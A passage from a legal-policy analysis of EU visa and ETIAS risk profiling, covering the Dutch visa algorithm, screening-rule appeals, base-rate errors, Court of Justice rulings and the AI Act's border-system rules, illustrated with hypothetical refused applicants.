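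The judges gave little argument for this division. Its defenders can point out that a Dutch court cannot compel a Hungarian security service to open its files, and that the Schengen system would work badly if every court could overrule every other state's warnings. But the whole burden falls on the applicant, who needs two lawyers and must pay two sets of fees for one family visit, and who depends on whatever remedy the objecting state provides. To reduce this burden, the Court of Justice required national rules to prevent courts from finally dismissing an appeal before the applicant has had a practical chance to use her rights, for example by letting the objecting authority join the case. The Court also noted that a state may issue a visa valid only for its own territory, despite an objection, if it considers this necessary on humanitarian grounds, in the national interest or because of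 international obligations. The Netherlands could have used this power to admit K.A. to see her children.

### How closely the court looks

The same judgment defined how thoroughly a court must examine an ordinary refusal. Judges must consider all the factual and legal material in the file on which the authority relied, not only whether the consulate ticked a permitted box. But because consulates have broad discretion, judges ask only whether the refusal rests on a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and contains no manifest error.

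How this test applies to a risk profile is an open question. The cook's lawyer would argue that a profile contains facts only about earlier travellers who resembled her, so it cannot be a solid basis for doubting that she will go home. The government would reply that *Koushkaki* allows a consulate to consider the general situation in her country, and that a profile measures this more exactly. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a statistic on overstays by recent visitors from her city, but the second half of the *Koushkaki* test also requires the consulate to examine her own circumstances. If her file contains a work contract, a lease and a return ticket, and nobody explained why they were insufficient, she has a good case even under a lenient standard.

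An appeal can succeed too late to help the applicant. In June 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on foreign students whom Belgium had refused visas shortly before the academic year. According to EMN Belgium's *EU Court confirms that student-visa appeals must remain effective through timely decision-making*, states need no special urgent procedure, but they must decide applications and appeals early enough for a court's review to make a difference. Student visas fall under a different EU law from Schengen visas, but the principle comes from the same right to an effective remedy. A Schengen applicant with a fixed date, such as a cook who wants to attend a wedding in May, would want to rely on it.

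### Refusals, appeals and data requests

Schengen consulates received about 11.7 million short-stay visa applications in 2024 and refused nearly 15 percent, according to the European Commission's annual statistics. France, which handles the most applications, refused about 16 percent. Estonia, which the Commission took to court that autumn, refused about 27 percent. The statistics list applications and refusals by consulate but do not count appeals, so they do not show how many refusals reached a judge or how many applicants won.

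German consulates used to reconsider visa refusals for free if the applicant wrote to them, a procedure called remonstration. The Federal Foreign Office ended it worldwide in July 2025, so an applicant must now apply again or sue in Berlin. *El Hassani* allows this because applicants can still go to court. But for someone abroad without a lawyer, a letter was probably more useful than a lawsuit.

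Applying again is often cheaper than suing, but the Visa Code requires consulates to record each refusal in the Visa Information System (VIS), where the next consulate can see it. Applicants can request the data the VIS holds about them. There were only a few dozen such requests from 2011 to 2015, while consulates were handling around 15 million applications a year. Karaiskou and Vavoula report that the data protection authorities jointly supervising the VIS saw a particular need to inform rejected applicants of their rights.

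The revised VIS rules address part of this. Authorities must now explain in clear and plain language how they use data, and they must answer a request within one month, where some states had previously allowed themselves a "reasonable" time. An applicant can send her request to any member state, which has seven days to contact the state that entered the data. The Commission had also proposed giving the information orally where necessary, which would have helped applicants who read poorly, but the EU legislators dropped that provision.

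### Risk indicators in the Visa Information System

The same reform, Regulation 2021/1134, adopted in July 2021, adds screening to the Visa Information System, which had mainly stored applications and decisions. In early 2026, Karaiskou and Vavoula expected the new functions to start within the year. The system will compare each application with police, border and asylum databases and with risk profiles, which the regulation calls "specific risk indicators".

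According to Parltrack's *2018/0152A(COD) Visa Information System (VIS)*, a summary on a site that follows EU legislation, the indicators will apply to every short-stay application. They will contain no personal data and will be based on statistics and information from member states on threats, health risks and abnormal rates of refusal or overstay. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, occupation, destination, country of first entry and purpose of travel. For example, an indicator might flag young men from one city who say they are visiting relatives in Spain but plan to land in Belgium.

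An officer decides every visa application and, as in ETIAS, must assess the risk individually. Even if the system flags nothing, the officer checks matters it does not cover, such as whether the applicant can pay for her stay. But like the ETIAS rules, the visa rules do not require the officer to consider the facts of the case, so a court may find it hard to tell whether the officer assessed the risk individually or simply accepted the system's result.

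The form that reaches the applicant predates all this. Its current version comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1155 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) and has 17 boxes, none of which mentions profiling. Karaiskou and Vavoula identify four that could hide a hit from an indicator:

- box 7, for a threat to public policy or internal security;
- box 8, for a threat to public health;
- box 9, for a threat to a member state's international relations;
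- box 13, for reasonable doubts about the applicant's intention to leave before the visa expires.

Box 13 is likely to matter most, since overstay rates are among the statistics behind the indicators and its wording fits almost anyone. Box 9 seems the least likely of the four, because an occupation or a home city has little to do with diplomatic relations. For the Bolivian cook, a tick in box 13 could mean that an officer disbelieved her employer's letter, that a statistical rule flagged her, or both, and each possibility calls for a different appeal.

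The form ends with space for additional remarks, which the officer can apparently leave blank. Box 6, for an entry ban in the Schengen Information System, has a space for the name of the state that issued the ban, but boxes 7 to 9 have no such space. After *R.N.N.S.*, officials must name an objecting state in the remarks, but no ruling yet obliges them to mention a risk indicator. The cook could argue that they must, because *R.N.N.S.* requires that applicants be able to learn the reasons for a refusal, and *Ligue des droits humains* requires that people be able to understand how screening criteria work. Karaiskou and Vavoula propose that the remarks always state whether automated processing played a part. Officials could do this without revealing the indicator, so concern about applicants gaming the system is a weak reason not to.

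### The Dutch profiling system

The Netherlands began profiling visa applicants without telling them years before the EU reform. In April 2023 the newspaper NRC and the journalism collective Lighthouse Reports used leaked documents to reveal that the Dutch foreign ministry had been calculating risk scores for short-stay applicants since 2015. DutchNews' *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023) reported that the ministry's own privacy chief had recommended dropping the system, but the ministry was still using it.

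According to the investigation, the system had profiled millions of people by nationality, gender and age. It moved people it rated high risk to an "intensive track", which could delay their applications considerably. Niels Westerlaken, the ministry's data protection officer, had urged the ministry in 2022 to stop the profiling immediately. The Curaçao Chronicle reported that he objected to the software sending all young men from Suriname, a former Dutch colony, to the intensive track. It also reported that applicants on the quick track received visas much more often.

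That difference may exist because the profiles correctly identified weaker applications, or because the extra scrutiny led to more refusals. If one in ten applicants in both groups has a defect in her papers, and officers find every defect on the intensive track but only half on the quick one, they will refuse 10 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. If the ministry then builds new profiles from those refusals, the figures will seem to confirm the old ones.

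In May 2023 the Dutch data protection authority summoned the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain the system in person, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023). The authority had already spoken several times with the data protection officer and demanded documents from the ministry. Digital Watch's *The issue with the Dutch visa application algorithm* reported that the minister was also asked to clarify how the ministry had used the algorithm in specific visa applications.

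The ministry kept the system. In March 2025 the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public government register, still listed it as in use under the title *Information Supported Decision*, with a start date of 2017 rather than 2015. In the entry, the ministry describes two comparisons. The system checks the applicant, her host and any employer against information the ministry already holds, and it uses simple if-then rules to compare the application with profiles drawn from similar past cases. The result is advice to the officer on how closely to examine the file. The ministry maintains that this advice is never a ground for refusal and that its impact is therefore minimal.

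The conclusion does not follow, because advice on where to look more closely can change who gets a visa without appearing among the stated reasons. The ministry compares officers' final decisions with the algorithm's advice to check that officers are not following it blindly. The results would be the best available evidence on whether human review works, but the register entry does not include them. The ministry has not published its data protection assessment either.

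K.A. applied to this ministry in January 2018, when the system was already running by both accounts of its start date. The Court of Justice did not mention profiling in her case, and Germany's objection was enough to explain the refusal. If Germany had not objected and an officer on the intensive track had refused her because of doubts that she would go home, she would have received a form with a different box ticked and no indication that software had selected her for closer scrutiny.

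## ETIAS screening rules and refused travel authorisations

ETIAS, the EU's system for travellers who need no visa, will approve most applications before any officer sees them, whereas an officer reads every Schengen visa application, whatever the software advises. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets out the ETIAS rules, which determine how much of a refusal Benítez could see and dispute.

### Repeated delays

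Nobody has been refused an ETIAS travel authorisation yet, because the system has not opened. The EU first hoped to start it in 2021, and at the end of 2025 national authorities were still preparing for a launch in autumn 2026. In July 2026 the launch slipped to 2027 (Price, 2026, *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*). In August the EU dropped the date, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributed this to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, a database that records when foreign visitors cross the external borders of the Schengen Area. The management board of eu-LISA, the agency that runs these databases, was due to discuss a revised plan in September.

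ETIAS still had no launch date in mid-October, according to Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026). The application website had not opened, but Frontex and ECTAA, an association of European travel agents, had found more than 150 fraudulent sites aimed at travellers. Once the real site opens, people will be able to travel without an authorisation for a transitional period of at least six months.

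### What the applicant submits

In *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025), Belgium's constitutional court, the Cour constitutionnelle, described the procedure step by step when it ruled on the law that created the Belgian national unit. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, had asked the court to annul that law.

The applicant fills in a form on a website or phone app and pays a fee, which the Commission has raised from €7 to €20. People under 18 or over 70 pay nothing. The applicant gives personal details and answers three questions, about criminal convictions, stays in war zones and past orders to leave a country. Ligue des droits humains objected that this is more data than a visa applicant has to supply. The form does require more, but visa applicants also have to give fingerprints and hand over papers about their jobs and money.

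Under Article 20 of the ETIAS Regulation, the software checks, for instance, whether an applicant's passport has been reported stolen, whether a state has banned her from entry, and whether she overstayed on an earlier visit. Any match counts as a hit, and so does a "yes" to any of the three background questions on the application form. An officer will therefore always examine the file of an applicant who admits an old conviction.

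The software also searches the ETIAS watchlist (Article 34), where Europol and the member states list people they suspect of terrorism or serious crime. They may also list someone who has not committed such an offence if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person will. Serious crime includes fraud, product piracy and forging administrative documents if national law punishes them with a maximum of at least three years in prison.

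Ligue des droits humains argued that the Belgian law did not make clear when the police or the intelligence services may put someone on the list. The court disagreed. Officers must enter everyone who meets the definition in Article 34, after checking that the information is accurate and important enough and that the person is not already in the Schengen Information System. The Belgian unit keeps a register of these entries, which regulators can inspect, but this does not help a traveller who does not know she is on the list.

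### How a screening rule comes about

Under Article 33, the Commission defines the risks, using statistics and evidence from member states, and must review them at least every six months. The Central Unit at Frontex translates each risk into indicators, which combine up to six traits: age range, sex, nationality, place of residence (country and city), level of education and occupation. A hypothetical rule might flag women in their twenties who live in Asunción, left school after secondary education and work in catering. Benítez would match it, as would every other young woman in the city with the same schooling and type of work. The rule could not distinguish between them, because the form has no questions about a lease, an employer's letter or a return ticket.

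Rules must be targeted and proportionate. They may not be based solely on sex or age, or at all on information that reveals, among other things, race, ethnic or social origin, religion or property. The ban on social origin is hard to reconcile with the permitted traits, because education, occupation and home city together give a good indication of a person's social class. Nobody has yet had to decide at what point a combination of them "reveals" it.

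The statistics may also be wrong. Overstay figures come from the Entry/Exit System, whose failures have delayed the launch. If border equipment fails to register a departure, the visitor appears to have overstayed. Enough such failures at one airport could make the nationalities that mostly fly through it look risky. A screening rule based on these figures would be unfair to Benítez even though every entry in her own file was correct.

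### From a hit to a refusal

If there is no hit, the system issues an authorisation, valid for three years or until the passport expires. If there is a hit, the Central Unit has 12 hours from the application to check it. This check should remove many mistaken matches with records, because staff can see, for example, that a banned person with the same name was born in a different decade. It will remove hardly any hits on screening rules, because staff can check only whether the applicant has the traits in the rule, and she nearly always will.

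The file then goes to a national unit, which normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application, or longer if it asks for documents or an interview. If no member state supplied the data behind the hit, Article 25 assigns the file to the country where the applicant intends to stay first. Since the Central Unit writes the screening rules, a hit on a rule alone would send Benítez's file to Spain. If Estonia refused her, an Estonian record was therefore probably involved. A refusal from Spain could have resulted from a screening rule or from a Spanish record on her.

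What the national officer must do depends on the kind of hit:

| Source of the hit | Duty of the national unit | What the applicant would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ban, or passport reported lost or stolen | Refuse | The record itself |
| Other records, such as an overstay or an earlier refusal | Assess the risk, then decide | The record, or the weight the officer gave it |
| A "yes" to one of the three questions | Assess the risk, then decide | The officer's assessment |
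| Watchlist | Assess the risk, then decide | An entry she may not be allowed to see |
| Screening rule | Assess the risk individually and never refuse automatically | The rule, or the officer's assessment |

The duty in the last row comes from Article 26(6). It is the main legal protection against profiling in ETIAS, but it depends on the officer's willingness to disagree with the system. Experiments with human reviewers give mixed results on that willingness. Unless the officer asks Benítez for documents, she has only the hit and the form, and the form contains only the facts that produced the hit. In practice, an individual assessment would have to begin with a request for more information. A lawyer could look for that request in the file, because without one it is hard to see what the officer assessed.

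The national unit may consult other countries, and must refuse the authorisation if one of them gives a negative opinion. Benítez would then face the same difficulty as the Egyptian applicant in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, whose visa the Netherlands refused because Hungary had objected.

In Belgium, who handles the file depends on the type of risk. A section of the National Crisis Centre deals with security and epidemic risks, after hearing from officials seconded by the police, the health ministry, customs and the civilian and military intelligence services. The Aliens Office, which refused the Syrian family in *M.N.*, deals with illegal immigration risks. Its officers may also search their own national database, so a refusal can rest on records outside the EU systems.

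The officer refused Benítez on the ground of "illegal immigration risk", which the regulation defines as the risk that a traveller will not meet the Schengen Borders Code's conditions for entry and stay. Those conditions cover the length and purpose of the trip and the money to pay for it. The officer may have doubted that Benítez would go home, that she could pay for two weeks in Madrid, or that the cousin existed.

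### The refusal notice, the appeal and a new application

Article 38 requires the notice to state the grounds for refusal. The Commission's standard form lists them: a lost or stolen passport, a security risk, an illegal immigration risk, an epidemic risk, an entry ban, an unanswered request for documents, a missed interview, and serious doubts about the truth of the application. The form also has a space where the officer can explain the decision in her own words. Benítez needs that explanation because a ticked box alone gives no facts to answer. An explanation that merely repeats the ground would not help.

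An applicant who is refused an ETIAS travel authorisation can appeal under Article 37 of the ETIAS Regulation, but must do so in the state that refused it. During the appeal, she can see the information in her application file, subject to data protection rules. In Belgium, the appeal is an action for annulment before the Aliens Appeals Board. If the Board annuls the refusal, the national unit has to decide again. The Board repeatedly ruled in favour of a Syrian family seeking a visa, but its rulings did not get them one.

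Article 64 covers errors in the data and sets the 30-day limit for answering a request for correction. If the Belgian unit rejects the request, Belgian law lets the applicant complain to a regulator, ask the president of the court of first instance for an order, or do both. The Data Protection Authority supervises most ETIAS processing, but separate bodies supervise the police and the intelligence services, so an applicant who does not know where the hit came from cannot tell which of the three to complain to.

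All this is slow for a two-week holiday. A new application costs 20 euros and may take minutes, and Article 37 forbids refusing it automatically because of an earlier refusal. Applying again makes sense if Benítez mistyped her passport number, but it is useless against a screening rule, because a truthful second application would contain the same age, city and job and produce the same hit. The system also keeps a refused application for five years, so the next officer will see the first refusal.

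Under Article 44, a state may also let someone in despite a refusal, but only to its own territory, and only on humanitarian grounds, in the national interest or because of an international obligation. Few travellers are likely to know about this option. It might help a person whose mother is dying in Madrid, but it is unlikely to help a tourist.

### Why most flagged travellers would be harmless

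When a risk is rare, a screening rule can flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. In an invented example, 30 million people apply in a year and one in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 3,000 dangerous applicants. A rule that flags 80 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else would correctly flag 2,400 people and wrongly flag about 300,000.

A flagged applicant would therefore have about a 1 in 126 chance of being a real risk, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an unscreened applicant. The rule would be informative, but more than 99 percent of the people whose files reached an officer would be harmless. The national units would together receive over 800 such files a day. Even if the officers recognised every dangerous person and cleared 95 percent of the harmless ones, they would wrongly refuse some 15,000 people, about six for every correct refusal. Six hundred dangerous applicants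 would receive an authorisation without any officer seeing their files.

A much larger share of the rule's hits would be correct if the risk were common. If one applicant in 100 overstayed, the same rule would flag 240,000 future overstayers and 297,000 other people, so nearly half of its hits would be correct. A government could fairly say that the first calculation concerns terrorism, whereas most refusals will probably concern immigration, but it would have to publish its overstay rates to support that argument.

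However, both calculations probably overstate the rule's accuracy. A rule based on six traits flags whole groups, so to match these figures, the flagged groups would have to contain 80 percent of the risky applicants and only 1 percent of the others. Traits such as age, schooling and city seem unlikely to separate people that accurately.

Police units in the EU use a comparable system under a 2016 directive, comparing air passengers' booking data with databases and risk criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the Court of Justice cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019. When officers checked the people the system had flagged, at least five out of six were false matches. This rate is much better than in the invented example, but it combines matches against risk criteria with matches against police databases, which start from a known person. It also doesn't measure how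 many dangerous passengers the system missed.

### What the Court of Justice required of passenger screening

The case began in July 2017, when the same Belgian association challenged Belgium's law on passenger data before the constitutional court. That court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which upheld the directive in June 2022 but interpreted it so narrowly that states had to change how they used it.

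The directive requires police to assess passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. They reasoned that with such a system it might be impossible to understand why the program had flagged a particular passenger. The officer's check would then be pointless, and the passenger could lose her right to an effective remedy, especially if she wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory.

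The Court also said that officers checking a hit need clear and objective criteria for deciding whether it is right and whether it is discriminatory, and that they must keep a record so that others can review their work. If the officers reach a different conclusion from the computer's result, theirs should prevail. The risk criteria must take account of facts both for and against the passenger. It would be hard for ETIAS screening rules to meet this last requirement, because a rule made of six traits has little room for facts in anyone's favour.

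Benítez argues that a passenger's right to understand how the screening works should let her learn at least that a screening rule exists, what kinds of data it combines and that it played a part in her case. A general page on the ETIAS website could cover the first two points, but it couldn't tell her that the rule played a part in her case.

The ruling concerns police use of airline data, so a government might argue that some of its limits do not apply to travel authorisations. That argument is weak for the ban on self-learning systems, because Article 33 makes the Central Unit responsible for defining, testing, revising and deleting the indicators, and a program that rewrote them on its own would breach the ETIAS regulation too. A harder case is software that finds patterns in past refusals and proposes new rules for staff to approve. The ban seems not to apply there, because a human has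 intervened. Yet the staff may be unable to explain the rule beyond the correlation, and Benítez would be no better able to understand it.

### The Belgian challenge to ETIAS

Ligue des droits humains raised this problem in its case against the Belgian ETIAS law. It argued that the screening rules involve artificial intelligence with criteria that are not fixed in advance, so applicants might be unable to find out which criteria were used. The Belgian government replied that the complaint was really about the EU regulation. The Cour constitutionnelle agreed that it could not review an EU regulation directly and declared this part of the case inadmissible without deciding whether the objection was right.

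The association also argued that travellers had no effective appeal against a refusal. This complaint failed because the association had challenged only the main law, and the right of appeal came from an amending act that the Belgian parliament passed four weeks later.

One complaint did reach the Court of Justice. It concerned the ETIAS regulation's definition of a security risk as a threat to "public policy, internal security or international relations" in any member state, which the Belgian law adopts. The association thought this definition too vague to justify processing so much personal data. The Belgian judges noted that the Commission has to specify the risks further, but they were still unsure, so they asked the Court whether the definition is precise enough. The Official Journal's *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026) records that the Court received the question on 17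 December 2025.

A finding that the definition is invalid would force the EU to rewrite part of the regulation, possibly before ETIAS has refused anyone. It would not directly help Benítez, whose refusal is based on the separate definition of illegal immigration risk, but her lawyer could make a similar argument against that one. The case shows the value of letting associations sue. Belgium lets them challenge a statute before it has harmed anyone, so they could bring this case while ETIAS was still being built, when no individual traveller could have.

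### The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board

The ETIAS regulation also created an advisory body, the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board. According to Frontex, the EU border agency, the board has five members. One is the agency's Fundamental Rights Officer, and the other four come from Frontex's Consultative Forum on fundamental rights, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection regulators.

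The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board regularly appraises how ETIAS affects fundamental rights and makes recommendations to the ETIAS Screening Board. The Screening Board consists of representatives of the national units and Europol, and the Central Unit must consult it about the screening rules. The Screening Board may also ask the Guidance Board for its opinion on particular rules and indicators.

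In June 2025 the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board discussed the method behind the screening rules and the criteria for assessing indicators in advance, according to *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, a notice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). In April 2026, FRA reported, the board discussed how to evaluate the rules both before and after use. An applicant's lawyer would want to see an evaluation done after use, because it could supply the figures that the invented example had to assume, namely how many people a rule flagged and how many of them officers then refused.

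The Board's second guidance note, on the right to an effective judicial remedy, appeared in autumn 2025. Riehle (2025) summarises it in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*. The note sets out the procedural duties that national units have under Article 47 of the Charter and the case law of the Court of Justice when they refuse an applicant. Applicants should receive clear reasons and have access to their files. The note also addresses transparency where a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling, as when a screening rule flags an applicant.

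The note is not binding, and national authorities and EU agencies were examining it at the end of 2025. A court could not penalise a national unit under the note for continuing to tick boxes without explanation. But if Benítez's refusal contains only a ticked box and a stock phrase, she could show a Spanish judge that a body including the EU's data protection regulators and a Frontex official had advised giving a fuller explanation. The judge would still have to find the duty to explain in Article 47.

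### Secret rules and evasion

Critics object that applicants cannot contest a screening rule they cannot see. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that the EU's enthusiasm for screening technology may further weaken foreigners' right to a remedy. For example, to prove that a rule discriminated against her, Benítez would have to know which traits it combined and how it treated other groups, and to prove that it was inaccurate, she would need its error rate. She has none of this information, and she may not know that a rule was involved.

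Defenders of secrecy reply that published rules would be easy to evade. If travellers knew that a rule flagged catering workers from Asunción, some would claim on the form to be office workers. Smugglers could choose clients who fitted no profile or coach the others, so the rules would mainly flag people who answered honestly.

The danger that applicants will use leaked screening rules to lie is small for traits that appear in the passport and greatest for education and occupation, which they report themselves. They could also give a false address, but this is riskier because an officer may ask for proof. However, occupation is so easy to falsify that it was never much use against determined liars, who can guess without a leak that a steady profession looks better than no job.

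Organised groups can also learn about the rules. An application without a hit should succeed within minutes, while one with a hit has to wait for an officer. A smuggler who submitted applications for twenty clients could compare the waiting times and work out which traits led to delays. Each attempt would need a real passport and a fee, and hits from other checks would make the pattern harder to see. The rules also change over time, so the knowledge would become outdated. Still, secrecy hampers a group that can apply repeatedly less than it hampers Benítez, who applies once and sees one result.

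The evasion argument therefore supports keeping the current rules off the internet, but not hiding from a refused applicant that a rule flagged her. Whether to tell her which of her traits mattered is less clear. This would reveal part of one rule to one person, as the Court of Justice already requires of credit agencies in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but a smuggler could collect such notices to work out the rules. The harm seems small if the traits are age, nationality or city, but the authority has a better case for telling only the judge if occupation was decisive. Rules that the Central Unit has withdrawn could be published with their error rates after a year or two, when they would be of little use to smugglers but still very useful to researchers and associations.

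Even a judge may have trouble obtaining the rule. Benítez would sue the Spanish national unit, but the rule belongs to the Central Unit at Frontex in Warsaw, which is not a party to her case. *Ligue des droits humains* requires that the court be able to examine the criteria, so Frontex should have to supply them, though no court has yet tested this for ETIAS. If the Spanish judge then found the rule discriminatory, he could annul the refusal because the officer had relied on the rule without a proper assessment. But only the EU's own courts may declare an act of an EU agency invalid, so to challenge the rule he would have to refer the question to Luxembourg, as the Belgian judges did, and wait perhaps a year and a half for an answer. Meanwhile, the rule could keep flagging other young cooks from Asunción unless the Central Unit withdrew it.

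## The EU AI Act's rules for migration and border systems

If a Spanish judge examines the screening rule that flagged Benítez, it will matter who tested the rule and who supervised the officer. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for testing and supervision. It bans a few uses of AI, attaches detailed duties to uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. These duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act also lets individuals complain and, in some cases, demand an explanation.

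### Which migration systems are high-risk

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its point 7 covers four kinds of system used by public authorities or EU agencies:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess a risk, including a security risk, a risk of irregular migration or a health risk, posed by someone who intends to enter or has entered a member state;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits and related complaints, for instance by judging whether evidence is reliable;
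- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except those that verify travel documents.

Point 7 covers these systems only where EU or national law permits their use, so it does not authorise a government to buy a lie detector. The Act does not forbid one either, because its ban on software that infers emotions applies only in workplaces and schools.

The second item closely matches ETIAS, whose three official risks are security, illegal immigration and epidemics. The third matches the profiling of visa applicants. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, Benítez would have to argue about whether the officer really took the decision, but that question does not affect a system's classification under the AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement cannot take a system out of the high-risk class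 because it does not change the system's purpose.

Providers can avoid the high-risk classification if their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. A government might claim this exemption for software that only tells officers which files to read closely, which is how the Dutch foreign ministry describes its visa profiling. However, the consultancy Management Solutions notes in *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The ministry would instead need to argue that its software is not AI.

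### What makers and authorities must do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it to keep logs. Under Article 14, the provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its result.

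Providers mostly check their own compliance. Within Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A body that built a risk-scoring tool for travellers would therefore certify its own tool.

An authority that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under Article 26(11), it must also tell people that a high-risk system is being used to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty may help a foreign applicant more than any other, since neither the visa nor the ETIAS refusal form mentions profiling. For law enforcement uses, the less generous information rules of the police data directive apply instead.

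Before first using such a system, a public authority must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27). The assessment must describe how and how often the authority will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. An honest assessment of a rule about young catering workers in Asunción would name them as an affected group and explain how one of them could complain from Paraguay. The authority sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but need not publish the full assessment.

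In ETIAS, several bodies would share these duties. The national unit looks like a deployer, and eu-LISA, which develops and maintains the central system, looks like a provider. Frontex, which writes the screening rules, could be either. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act against eu-LISA and Frontex, and a national regulator enforces it against the national unit.

### Do ETIAS and visa profiling count as AI?

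These rules apply only if the software is an AI system, and neither the ETIAS Regulation nor the reformed visa database rules use the term. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) make being an AI system the first condition. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people.

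If Frontex staff read a report on overstays and wrote the rule about young catering workers in Asunción themselves, the software only compares a few fields on a form, as a spreadsheet filter does, and is probably not AI. If a program found the same combination by analysing thousands of past refusals, it would have inferred something, at least when the rule was made.

An agency could exploit this distinction by running the learning program in its own offices, having staff approve the rules the program proposes, and loading those rules into a simple filter. It could then argue that only the filter assesses travellers and that the filter is not AI. Benítez's lawyer would answer that the program and the filter form one system with one purpose. This argument seems stronger, because otherwise a provider could avoid the Act by splitting its software in two, but the Act's text does not settle the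 question.

Scholars differ on whether to call ETIAS AI. Fink (2024), in *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fundamental Rights*, treats its risk assessment as AI and notes that the ETIAS Regulation calls the screening rules "an algorithm enabling profiling". But an algorithm can be any fixed procedure, including a hand-written list. Karaiskou and Vavoula reserve the term AI for machine learning and use the broader term algorithm-assisted decision-making, which covers ETIAS whether or not it uses machine learning.

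The Act offers some support for Fink's view. It sets a special deadline for AI components of certain EU databases, and the list of those databases, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex X*, includes the ones for visas and ETIAS. The legislators evidently expected these databases to use AI, though not necessarily in their screening rules. The most likely use is biometric matching, because modern software for comparing faces and fingerprints learns from examples. Fink reports that the EU agreed a €300 million contract with Idemia and Sopra Steria in 2020 for a biometric matching system.

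The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add a catalogue of AI types that includes expert and knowledge-based systems, which reason from knowledge that people have written down. Software can therefore count as AI even if people wrote its rules. Still, an expert system combines many rules to reach a conclusion, whereas a screening rule only checks whether six fields match.

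Hand-written ETIAS rules and the if-then rules in the Dutch visa system therefore probably fall outside the Act. This is odd for applicants, because a crude rule written by an official can discriminate as badly as one found by a machine, and applicants cannot tell which kind flagged them.

### The exceptions for border authorities

Providers of high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them, must normally register them in a public EU database. Under Article 49(4), systems for migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement go into a non-public section that only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities can access. These entries omit the impact assessment summary and the description of the system's data and operating logic. A regulator can demand the underlying documents, but an applicant, journalist or association cannot learn from the register that a system exists.

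Governments defend this secrecy as a security measure. A forger who knew which document scanner a country had bought could practise on the same model, and a hostile state could look for weaknesses in a named product. These are good reasons to hide some technical details, but much weaker reasons to hide the fact that a ministry profiles visa applicants. The Dutch foreign ministry describes its own profiling system in a public national register and still uses it. Legislators could have made the name, purpose and impact summary of each system public and restricted only the technical description.

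Article 14(5) generally forbids authorities to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera that compares passing faces with a watchlist, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may make an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The practical argument for the exception is that a small border post may not have two trained officers on duty at night.

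A second check can remove many errors. If one officer wrongly confirms 5 percent of false matches, two officers judging independently would both confirm only 0.25 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because both officers see the same two photographs and may make the same mistake when the faces are similar. The exception probably makes no difference to the Bolivian cook who applies for a Spanish visa. She knowingly gives her fingerprints at a consulate, so the comparison is not "remote" and the two-person rule would not cover it anyway. If the system wrongly matched her to someone else's entry ban, the match would get only the ordinary human oversight.

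The EU's own databases have a later deadline. Their AI components have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in service before 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. The argument for the delay is that consulates and border posts across Europe depend on these connected databases, so a hasty change to one could disrupt the others. This worry has some basis, because failures of the Entry/Exit System have held up ETIAS.

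Critics see the exceptions as part of a pattern. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that governments have long tried out controversial technology on migrants and refugees, who have little power to contest it. The late deadline is less of a privilege than it seems, because national authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line, and private companies need not do so unless they significantly change the design. But unlike people affected by an older recruitment tool, the foreigners in a visa database cannot vote for stricter rules.

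### The dates after the Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. Parliament and the Council adopted it as Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and that many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. As of December 2026, these dates apply:

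| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | Since 2 February 2025, apart from later additions |
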